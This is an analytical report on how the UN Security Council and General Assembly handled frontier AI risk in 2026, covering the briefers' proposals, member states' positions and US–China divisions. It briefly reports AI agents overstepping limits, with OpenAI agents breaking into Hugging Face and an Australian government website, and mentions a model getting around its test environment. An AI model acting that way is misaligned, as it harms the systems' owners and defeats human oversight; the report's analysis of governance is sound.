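The incidents, by contrast, are well documented but hard to describe as a threat to peace. In July, one American company's agents broke into another American company, Hugging Face. The Australian case is a better argument for Council attention. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that, while the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website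 in June. If a foreign intelligence officer had done that, Australia would have known which government to complain to, but this was an American company's product and no government had sent it.

Precedent partly supports France's position. In September 2014 the Council unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although a virus has no government and no intentions. The precedent on climate change goes against France. In December 2021 twelve of the fifteen members supported a resolution on climate and security, but Russia vetoed it, arguing among other things that the subject belonged in other UN bodies.

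Russia had made a similar point at the Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, when its deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should discuss AI and said specialised forums were already doing so. The objection has since become stronger in one respect, because the Assembly now has a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue in which every country takes part. Only fifteen countries have a seat on the Council, and the United States and China have a veto there.

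The legal standard the Council must meet depends on what it wants to do. Under Article 34 of the Charter, it may investigate any situation that might lead to international friction, and it can hear a briefing without meeting even that standard. To impose duties on states, it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. France needed to meet only the lower standard, and no government has yet tried to meet the higher one for AI.

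### What was new after three earlier meetings

Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described the meeting as the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc. The Council had already held three formal meetings on AI, and risk was on the agenda from the start, so it would be wrong to call this the first meeting on AI or its risks. A July 2023 news report carried by ThePrint was headlined *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

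| Date | Chair | Meeting | Briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for international peace and security | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, United States | AI and international peace and security | António Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) |
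| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, Republic of Korea | High-level open debate on AI | António Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, France | AI and international security | Yoshua Bengio; Sam Altman; Amodei and Clément Delangue by video |

The 2023 discussion was mostly about risks from how people use AI. The United States warned against governments using it to censor and repress, though China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse". The meeting's formal title, as given in the transcript in Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, listed opportunities before risks. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* counts 19 speakers in two hours and twelve minutes at the December 2024 meeting, or about seven minutes each, which is enough time to state a position but not to examine anyone else's.

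The open debate of 2025 was the most similar to the French meeting, and Bengio briefed that one too, by video, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But its speakers discussed every use of AI, and worried most about its use as a weapon. They called AI a "double-edged sword", according to the opening summary of the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Guterres asked for a treaty against autonomous weapons without human control by the end of 2026, three months after the French meeting, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

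Members have also discussed AI in informal sessions that leave no official record. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 that covered hate speech, among other subjects, according to Security Council Report's forecast.

Companies had briefed the Council before. In 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told it that governments could not leave AI development to private companies alone, and Amodei and Altman made a similar point three years later. But in 2026 the speakers had incidents to discuss. OpenAI and Anthropic had both built models that got into other people's systems, and one of those models had attacked Delangue's company. Guterres, who had briefed all three earlier meetings, was not among the four speakers, so the Council heard the warning from the industry and a scientist.

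### What the four briefers proposed

**Yoshua Bengio**, who published his remarks as *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, asked for more than any other speaker. He named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control. He said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and then that it is safe to deploy. The check before training would also cover models that a developer never releases, such as OpenAI's research model in July.

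Bengio wants states to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Insurers price risk, so a careless developer would pay more, and one that no insurer would cover could not operate. Nuclear energy is a less encouraging precedent than he suggested, because private insurers would not cover a full reactor disaster. The United States therefore capped what an operator could owe in 1957, and many other countries adopted caps too. A catastrophe caused by AI agents would probably be at least as hard to insure.

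Bengio also asked for scientific independence from the companies, a common definition of AI incidents with a shared reporting mechanism, and international agreements supporting technical work on AI that is safe by design. He co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, but the Assembly told the Panel not to prescribe policy, so these are best read as his own proposals.

**Sam Altman** said he largely agreed with Bengio. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he saw two main dangers, that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands, and did not include misuse. To show how fast the technology was moving, he told the Council that an OpenAI model had that month solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

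Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, no developer could meet that standard, because nobody can show that a risk is zero. Aviation regulators instead require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be no more likely than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Altman also offered a softer test, that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives a slightly fuller version, in which a company needs strong evidence that people can align the system (make it pursue the goals they intend), monitor it and keep it safe. Neither version specifies how strong the evidence must be or whom the company has to convince.

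Altman mainly asked governments for common standards for measuring what a model can do, assessing its risks and keeping people in charge of it, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. OpenAI had published a similar proposal the day before. Altman added that the standards should not protect leading companies and should work for developers who publish their models as well as those who do not. He also wanted fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities.

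**Dario Amodei** designed his proposals for governments that distrust each other. According to Xinhua, he saw misuse and loss of control as the two major risks and suggested cooperation in three areas:

- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- evaluation and verification systems, with which states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments
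- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents

The biological example is a clever choice because the United States, China and Russia have all been parties to the Biological Weapons Convention for decades. That treaty already forbids developing such weapons by any means, including AI. A new agreement would add something only if it required states to ensure that models on their territory do not help anyone develop them. The convention also shows how much harder Amodei's second area is. Governments found it easy to ban the weapons but have failed for half a century to agree on how to verify compliance. The convention has never had inspectors, and negotiations to create a verification system collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

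**Clément Delangue** made the most unusual argument of the four, that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He wanted others to be able to learn from an attack. Traces from the July incident would have answered many of the questions that outside analysts could not pursue. Future attackers would also learn from published traces what had worked, so somebody would have to decide what to remove and how long to wait before publication.

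According to Xinhua, Delangue saw the biggest danger in unequal access to powerful AI: attackers may have better tools than defenders, and a handful of companies and countries may have far more than everybody else. His own company, Hugging Face, is a good example. When it was attacked in July, it used a Chinese model to help defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, Reuters reported. The American tools' safeguards, meant to stop attackers, had hindered the company's defence. Delangue concluded that more people should have open-source AI tools. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this, since it makes its living from hosting such models.

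### Where the briefers disagreed

Bengio said that the companies admit their products carry catastrophic risks, yet say they are locked in a race to make those products more powerful. He told the Council that the race results from the companies' choices and "is not a law of nature." The companies had said that they would slow down if they could. Bengio said that they can, but that nobody should count on them to do so.

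Altman spoke next. He denied that OpenAI was locked in a race and said it had slowed down on its own before and would do so again, but he did not defend the claim that Bengio had attacked. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but said the risks were bigger than any one company. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models in the week since their calls to pace frontier AI development. Those releases may have been safe, but they do not suggest that either company was slowing down.

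Bengio is right that a company can slow down, and Altman in effect conceded this. But a company cannot make its competitors slow down too, which is why Amodei asks for coordination. Bengio's speech does not really deny this. He proposes licences and international agreements, the remedy one would choose if one expected voluntary restraint to fail. The practical difference is over what companies are responsible for until those measures are in place. If the race is a choice, a company that goes on training a model it considers dangerous is responsible for doing so, whatever its competitors do.

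They also differed over who should judge whether a system is safe. Bengio would have independent experts judge it before training and again before deployment, with a licence depending on their judgement. Altman's test leaves the judgement to the developer until governments agree on standards. Amodei's verification would let states check each other, which is useful against a rival power but does less for a country with no experts of its own.

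Delangue disagreed with the other three about secrecy and tone. Once a developer publishes a model's files, nobody can recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. It is hard to see how Bengio's licences would work for a model that anyone can copy. Delangue also warned the Council against science-fiction imagery and fear-based stories about AI. Barrot, who chaired the meeting, used such imagery when he compared the present state of AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

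### What the members said

Barrot also compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age. He said the world must regulate AI, just as with the atom, to get the most from it and avoid the worst, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. That history reflects less well on the Council than he may have intended. In 1946 the UN created an Atomic Energy Commission that answered to the Security Council, but the United States and the Soviet Union quickly deadlocked in it, partly over whether the veto should apply to violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency was created a decade later through a separate process.

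尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported for Xinhua that Barrot wanted AI's capabilities to develop in step with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and build a global mechanism to govern AI. These requests went further than the Call, which did not place its proposed institution inside the UN.

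The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the company heads were saying the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, that the companies are transparent and that countries are better prepared for incidents. Britain planned to pursue this mainly through the G20, which it would chair in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards there. The G20 has no veto, but it works by consensus, so Britain would still need the agreement of the United States, China and Russia, which are all members. Unlike the Council, the G20 cannot make binding decisions.

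Russia sent its deputy permanent representative. According to 尚 and 谭, he put human control over AI first, as nearly everyone did that week, but said that each state should decide on its own controls and that international dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. An intergovernmental process would keep companies and independent scientists, the only people who briefed the Council that day, out of the rule-making. Requiring consensus would let any single government block a rule.

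The United States opposed new global governance structures, and China called for solidarity and for giving development and safety equal weight. The news agencies reported almost nothing from the ten elected members, but three of them, Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia, had made some of their views known by signing the Call two days before.

### No agreed text, and the votes for one

The meeting does not appear to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement. The accounts by the Associated Press, Reuters and Xinhua mention neither, and a briefing does not require one. France got an afternoon of attention and a public record of where the large powers stood.

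A presidential statement would be the obvious next step, but all fifteen Council members would have to agree to it. They disagree on whether frontier AI needs international rules, and negotiations have been difficult even on terrorism, which they all oppose. On 11 September, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on New York and Washington, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the talks had been tense, partly over new language on technology.

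A Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto. Bahrain, Denmark, Latvia and France, which had joined the Call by 24 September, are on record for stronger international oversight. Britain did not sign the Call but argued in the chamber for global standards. If all five voted in favour, sponsors would need four more votes from among Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Greece, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. That seems possible, especially if the text promised poorer countries access to the technology. But China, Russia and the United States would all have to vote for it or abstain. Russia's insistence on national control and the American rejection of global governance each make a veto likely for anything resembling the Call. Denmark's term on the Council also ends in December 2026.

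The sponsors could try something much smaller. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 has a mandate until November 2032, and the Council could ask it to study whether national laws cover AI systems that help private groups make biological or chemical weapons. This would pursue Amodei's narrow agreement through an existing body. It would create no new governance structure, so the United States could abstain without contradicting itself, and it would leave the controls to national law, as Russia prefers. But it would not address loss of control, the subject for which France had called the meeting.

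The Council might be able to create a working group on AI despite a permanent member's opposition, because the Charter lists the creation of subsidiary bodies among the Council's procedural powers, and procedural decisions need only nine votes. In practice, a permanent member can insist that the question is substantive and veto a decision to treat it as procedural, and the Council has usually created such bodies by agreement. A working group that the United States opposed would also have little access to the companies it most needed to hear from.

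### Why the Council is "unwired" for AI

On 9 September, two weeks before the meeting, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published *Aware but Unwired*, a study of how the Council handles AI. Council members had debated AI repeatedly, issued statements and heard warnings from Guterres, scientists and companies. On 2 September they had held an informal dialogue on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. *Aware but Unwired* argues that the Council still has no regular way to use this knowledge in its daily work.

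The Center traces this to the Council's design. The Council's founders expected identifiable actors, conduct that could be attributed to them, and threats that members would recognise. Conflicts that involve AI often have none of these. Private companies own the systems, outsiders can hardly observe how they work, and it is often unclear who was responsible for an attack. The Ebola decision shows that the Council can deal with a threat that nobody is behind if members want to, but Ebola had symptoms that doctors could confirm.

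The Center describes five gaps. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries, which takes up most of its time. It struggles to use its existing mechanisms to establish who is responsible when AI is involved. It has not worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39. And it lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own tasks, such as early warning, mediation, peacekeeping and sanctions monitoring.

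The French meeting partly filled the first of these gaps, but only for one afternoon. Members heard from four people who know the technology well, but three of them run companies with a stake in the outcome, and no member gained a technical adviser it could consult afterwards. The July incident illustrates the problem of responsibility, since the world learned who was behind it only because OpenAI identified its own models. If the developer had kept silent, or had been a company in a state hostile to the victim's, the Council would have had no way to find out.

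The part of the study most relevant to France's argument concerns Article 39. Without some shared idea of what would count as a threat, members would have to argue about the law in the middle of a crisis, and any permanent member that wanted to delay would have an easy excuse. Members could hold a non-binding discussion in advance about whether, for example, an AI agent that disables another country's power grid without orders from any government would qualify.

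The Center sees no consensus among the permanent members for a new subsidiary body or a separate agenda item on AI, and recommends adapting existing arrangements. It suggests holding recurring briefings, routinely considering AI in country-specific analysis, making fuller use of the Council's expert groups to monitor violations that involve technology, and clarifying Article 39. This is sensible advice, and the reactions of Russia and the United States two weeks later support its pessimism about anything larger. However, the study covers only AI in armed conflict, such as its use in targeting, disinformation and sanctions evasion. An expert group that monitors an arms embargo can look for AI-guided drones, but has no reason to visit a San Francisco laboratory where a model is getting around its test environment.

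### The Council after September

Puel introduced Barrot's text of 30 October as a look back at an unprecedented sequence of events in the Council, and Barrot reportedly regards the effort that began there as irreversible. "Unprecedented" is a fair description of the subject and the speakers, but "irreversible" is harder to defend because the meeting left no mandate, reporting date or request to the Secretary-General, any of which would have obliged the Council to return to frontier AI. France's next Council presidency is about fifteen months away. The Paris Call of 9 November is better evidence for Barrot's view, since governments and companies made written commitments there, but France arranged it outside the UN.

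The Council returned to AI on 24 November, under the presidency of Latvia, another signatory of the Call. The subject was conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change. Autonomous weapons, drones and disinformation were prominent, and Guterres told the ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The theme was closer to the Center's concerns than to those of the September briefers.

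Guterres nevertheless brought frontier AI into the debate. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that he asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. He said the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology earned public trust because others held them to account, and that AI companies should have to earn it the same way. Bengio had used the same three industries in September to argue for licences.

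He also warned that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe" and repeated his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But he pointed the Council's members to the General Assembly's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel for the work on frontier AI. Every country has a voice in the Dialogue, and the Panel gives them all the same evidence.

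## What leaders said about AI in the general debate

Every delegation can speak in the general debate, including the great majority that had no seat at France's Security Council meeting. Of the 194 delegations that spoke between 22 and 28 September, 128 raised AI, compared with five in 2022. Both figures come from Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, who said in closing the debate that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

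### What the count of 128 measures

Two thirds of the delegations, 128 in all, mentioned AI in their speeches. That count is a fair measure of attention, but it shows little about what governments want. A speaker who gave AI one sentence counts as much as Singapore's foreign minister, who proposed a treaty, and Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts as much as India. President Trump, who rejected global control of AI, is presumably counted too, so the 128 include both supporters and opponents of international rules.

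A leader who mentioned AI did not necessarily consider it a priority. Many of the speakers on the fourth day came from small island states. The summary of that day in Global Issues' *The Takeaway* (2026) covers climate finance, the oceans, military spending, water, shipping routes and the legacy of nuclear tests, but not AI. Bahrain and Kazakhstan had both signed the Call on the Monday, but the summary mentions only Bahrain's worry about blocked waterways and Kazakhstan's proposal for an international water organisation. Some of that day's speakers may well be among the 128 who mentioned AI, but AI was unlikely to be the main reason a prime minister whose country is losing land to the sea made the trip.

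Neither Global Issues nor Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports a figure for climate change or human rights, which weakens the comparison with AI because the gap could be small or large. The result also depends on what the UN's staff looked for. A speaker can discuss rising seas or the treatment of refugees without saying "climate change" or "human rights". AI has fewer other names, although Trump insisted on calling it "super intelligence".

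Rahman's starting point makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA78* (2023) recorded that AI governance was already the leading digital theme of the first day in September 2023, and that Guterres warned generative AI might take the world into more danger than it could control. Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 1 of UNGA80* reported that speakers on the opening day in 2025 called for universal guardrails.

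A second UN count is higher. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in November that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the high-level week, up from three in 2017. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the figure but doesn't explain how it was reached. Fewer leaders should have raised concerns about AI than mentioned it, so Gill's count probably includes speeches at other meetings that week.

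Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes AI's prominence to the summer's incidents and the insiders' warnings, so these must explain part of the final rise. If 2027 brings fewer of them, the number could fall without any government changing its policy.

### Legal limits and human control

Singapore made the most concrete proposal, a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly on 26 September that countries need common rules, testing standards and potentially a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports his view that it is too late to ask for a pause while the United States and China are speeding up, and that institutions able to set safeguards would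 help more.

He gave his reasons at an Asia Society discussion, which IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) covered. He saw three kinds of risk: people losing control of AI agents, rogue actors using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and convincing fake images and videos damaging public trust and political debate. He said that anyone who claims absolute control of the kill switch, even the system's creator, "is fooling you". Yet he opposed halting AI or even putting the brakes on it, and compared it to a fast car, which needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road. These remarks are consistent if he meant that the brakes must exist before anyone needs them, but he did not say who would decide when to use them.

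In a framework convention, states first agree on an aim, some general duties and a regular meeting, and leave specific targets to later agreements called protocols. Balakrishnan cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as examples. Governments were able to negotiate the climate convention in about fifteen months because they did not have to settle how much anyone would cut emissions. They adopted it in May 1992, but the first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005. The law of the sea convention took nine years to negotiate, and the United States has never ratified it.

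For AI, this method would let countries join before they agree on a capability threshold or on inspections, neither of which the Call specified. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, set a partial precedent when it opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024. That convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and largely leaves national security to governments. Singapore's proposal would instead focus on safety, and every UN member could take part in the talks.

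Türkiye also supported an international legal framework, while Britain asked for global principles and standards, according to Channel Africa's *SA calls for Africa to be involved in AI research, governance*. The difference matters because a treaty, unlike a set of principles, is legally binding. South Africa was more interested in getting work started, and wanted a statement from this session of the Assembly committing the international community to developing a framework, as Whitehead reported in *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework* (2026).

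Members do not vote in the general debate, so South Africa would have to pursue such a statement in the months that follow, when the Assembly's six main committees negotiate and draft resolutions. This is a realistic aim because a resolution that only commits states to develop a framework needs a majority and can pass without US support.

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said that a handful of companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, and that failing to take up the regulation of big tech and AI would be unforgivable, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Bengio made a similar complaint about the race in the Council the next day. But Lula's main concern was that a few companies hold the power, which even a perfectly safe model from one of them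 would not address.

### Computing power, skills and a say in the rules

Developing countries warned that AI would open another global divide if computing power, data, skills and decision-making stayed in richer countries. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said the Global South could not simply be "a destination for data centres" while others decide about AI elsewhere. Foreign companies have built a large data centre industry in Malaysia, mostly in the southern state of Johor. The data centres use Malaysian land, water and electricity, but the companies that rent the chips decide what to run on them.

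South Africa asked for African participation in AI research and governance. India defended each country's right to develop systems that suit its own priorities, Channel Africa reported. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. He said his government would set up a global AI hub where international organisations, development banks, companies and universities would work together to apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security.

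Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, called for developing countries, particularly small island states, to have a meaningful role in shaping AI, according to ZIZ Broadcasting Corporation's *Hanley Urges Voice for Small States in AI Future* (2026). The Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, wanted these countries included from the outset. He warned that access to the technology will mean little to countries without the capacity to use and sustain it, The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026) reported that week.

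These speakers feared exclusion from both the technology and the rule-making, and solving one problem would not solve the other. Zambia, for example, could join negotiations without a university in Lusaka getting any chips, or receive donated chips without gaining a vote.

Figures support the fear of exclusion from rule-making. A 2024 UN report found that 118 countries belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. Those seven are the members of the G7, which Støre had mentioned as a place where the Call might go next. That would again leave most of the 118 outside, which helps explain their preference for the UN. In January the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, had welcomed the Global Dialogue as a platform within the organisation,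 in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026). In Kenya, Kihaki's *African leaders push for greater say in global AI rules* described African leaders as increasingly taking their digital plans to the UN.

Access to the technology is a larger problem. In July, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunication agency, said 2.2 billion people were still offline, IT-Online reported. They need an internet connection and affordable electricity before any AI model is useful to them.

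Not everyone from the region thinks that more infrastructure should come first. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member of the Scientific Panel who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, argued that African countries should identify the problems they want to solve before choosing the technology, infrastructure and data. He said this in an interview during the high-level week, which Global Issues published as *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026). Microsoft sells computing services, so it may benefit if governments don't build their own. But the advice is sound, because a crop disease model that runs on a phone needs far less computing power than a national chatbot and may help more people.

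Developing countries had brought these demands to the Assembly before the July incident. When the 2025 debate closed, technology equity and the digital divide were leading themes in Digital Watch's *Digital on Day 6 of UNGA80*. The 2026 scare added safety to that agenda.

### Weapons, rights and public debate

Several delegations raised autonomous weapons, according to Channel Africa. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for more international cooperation in particularly sensitive areas, including AI in space, defence and cybersecurity, but France, which has a large arms industry, offered no concessions. Balakrishnan's worry about biological and chemical weapons concerned private groups, so the limits he had in mind would apply to terrorists and the AI models that might help them, not to armies.

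The Assembly's December 2024 vote on a resolution about autonomous weapons is better evidence of opinion than a count of speeches, because states had to take a position on a text. 166 states voted for the resolution, three voted against it and fifteen abstained.

Other speakers wanted to protect people from AI's effects on public life. Balakrishnan's third risk, fake images and videos that leave people unsure what to believe, applies to elections too, and Channel Africa lists the integrity of information among the concerns several countries shared. Bangladesh's ambassador, Irene Khan, addressed discrimination outside the general debate, at a UN event on 28 September for the 25th anniversary of the Durban Declaration against racism. She called for human rights and equality in AI development and urged countries not to let new technologies fuel hatred and violence, according to The Bangladesh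 Today's *Human rights, equality must be ensured in AI development* (2026).

Channel Africa's overview does not list jobs or children among the AI concerns, and neither do the Global Issues and Xinhua reports on Rahman's closing speech. Individual leaders may well have raised these issues, but they evidently did not stand out to observers in a week when the heads of the AI companies were warning of catastrophe.

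### Whether safety limits would shut countries out

Developing countries did not generally oppose limits on AI. South Africa wanted a framework, Brazil wanted regulation, and Singapore, which is small but rich, wanted a treaty. They disagreed about whom the limits should bind. Brazil has no frontier developer, so strict rules for such companies would do it little harm and might give it some influence over them. India hopes to build advanced models of its own. Requiring a global licence to train them could hold it back just as it begins, which helps to explain its emphasis on each country's freedom to choose.

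Countries split in a similar way over signing the Call. By 24 September the signatories included France, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye, but not Brazil, India, Malaysia or South Korea, whose speeches dwelt more on concentrated power, national choice or unequal benefits. These are only a few countries, and some may not have signed because nobody contacted them in time. Still, the split suggests that a promise not to widen the gap was not enough to win over the governments most worried about it.

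One reason may be that the Call promises little. It offers scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which would help a government judge a model somebody else has built. Developing countries also asked for computing power, data and a share in decisions, but the Call offers no chips, money or seat in a specific institution. The list of signatories stayed open and others joined later. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, Global Issues reported.

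Safety and access can conflict, depending on what access means. Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry. He also said the race to develop frontier models had already begun and France intended to take part. If every region trained frontier models, there would be more laboratories to inspect, more places from which AI agents could escape, and more governments with a reason to resist a slowdown. That kind of access would conflict with the limits that Bengio and others want.

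Macron said in his speech that countries must be able to audit models themselves and not "depend on a handful of private actors". Auditing a model takes chips and trained people, though far fewer than training a frontier model. An audit protects the country that carries it out and gives everyone else another check on the model. A hospital in Accra, for example, could learn from a Ghanaian institute how a model handles local languages, which a tester in London or San Francisco may never have checked.

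Gill said that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as breaches of computer systems. He cited the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, which counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. These teams help organisations stop cyberattacks and recover from them. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have none. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own security staff, needed days to shut out OpenAI's agents. A finance ministry with no team to call would probably need longer, and it might not notice the attack at all.

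Some safety measures would make this worse. The American safeguards that hindered Hugging Face's defenders in July would also hinder a ministry's defenders, and a rule against publishing powerful models would take away the Chinese model that the company used instead. A country that can't afford its own frontier model has a strong interest in free, downloadable ones. Few of the week's proposals for limits addressed that interest. Balakrishnan's convention could address it, since the countries that depend on such models would help negotiate it, but such broad participation would also make it slower to agree.

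### Rahman's summary and the commitments with a text

In his closing speech, Rahman said that many leaders had framed AI as a question of governance, asking who designs it, who benefits and who bears the risks. He quoted one speaker as saying, "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy. No algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility." He concluded that AI governance must be human-centred, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries, and must prevent a new divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology.

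An Assembly president's summary does not need governments' approval or bind them. This one is closer to Malaysia's speech than to Singapore's because it focuses much more on who should take part in governing AI than on what to forbid. Rahman had also said that the world must not close the door to innovation. Nearly all 128 delegations could accept that wording, but it is too broad to turn into a treaty article.

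He asked the Assembly to judge multilateral action by whether it changes realities on the ground. By that standard, the firmest result for developing countries came from outside the debate. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the UN Development Programme and the GSMA, the association of the world's mobile network operators, signed a partnership to strengthen AI in Africa. The partnership's stated priority is better access to computing power. The report appeared on 5 October, a week after the debate closed. Mobile operators are sensible partners because they already run networks and data centres across the continent. South Korea's hub is a firmer promise than most made in the debate because a named government has taken responsibility for it, though China Daily reported neither a budget nor an opening date.

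Small states got their own meeting, a summit on AI safety that Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, called for 23 November in Bridgetown. One discussion was reserved for access, inclusion and linguistic diversity, and none for military uses. The organisers expected pledges but planned no negotiated outcome. The main item was Guterres's proposal for a shared framework for managing AI risk, which countries could use to build their own safety institutions. Gill described it as neither a treaty nor regulation, which makes it easier for India to accept than a convention. The framework would also give a country with no testers a starting point, if somebody pays for the testers.

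## Why the United States rejected global AI governance and China backed it

President Donald Trump spoke on 22 September, the first day of the general debate. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* that Trump promised to encourage AI, not rein it in, and that US government documents would now call it "super intelligence". The next day, his science adviser told the Security Council that talks about AI must not turn into global governance. At the same meeting, China's ambassador asked for the UN to be the main channel for global AI governance.

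The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN Scientific Panel estimate cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Global limits on frontier AI would therefore fall mainly on these two countries. The United States would give up more by sharing decisions, while China could gain from rules that widened access to chips and models. Either government may also believe what it says, but these interests predict their positions fairly well.

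### What Trump and Kratsios told the UN

Trump's speech lasted about 38 minutes, and AI was only a small part of it. Roll Call's list of topics for the speech includes crime, weapons and war but not technology. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his call to leave AI "exactly where it is". He presumably meant the rules for AI, since the technology itself changes every month.

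The new name could cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future system that outperforms people at nearly everything, and members of Congress proposed a ban on such systems that same month. If officials use the word for every chatbot, it becomes harder to say what a ban would cover. The White House said that China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump himself said that Xi "seemed to like" it. Two months later, China's ambassador was still using the term "AI", at least in the English report by China's state news agency.

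Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, spoke for the United States in the Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he said worries about controlling AI are "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

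The United States was willing to talk and had sent a White House adviser to the first Global Dialogue in July. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests he feared that harmless meetings would lead to statements, then institutions, and eventually obligations. This had happened with climate change. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and had a treaty four years later. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, and Singapore used the climate treaty as a model for its proposed convention.

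The United States had taken this position a year earlier. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* described a clash with world leaders much like the one in 2026. So the July incident did not change the administration's position, and neither did the warnings from Altman and Amodei, who run two of the American companies it wants to protect from foreign rules.

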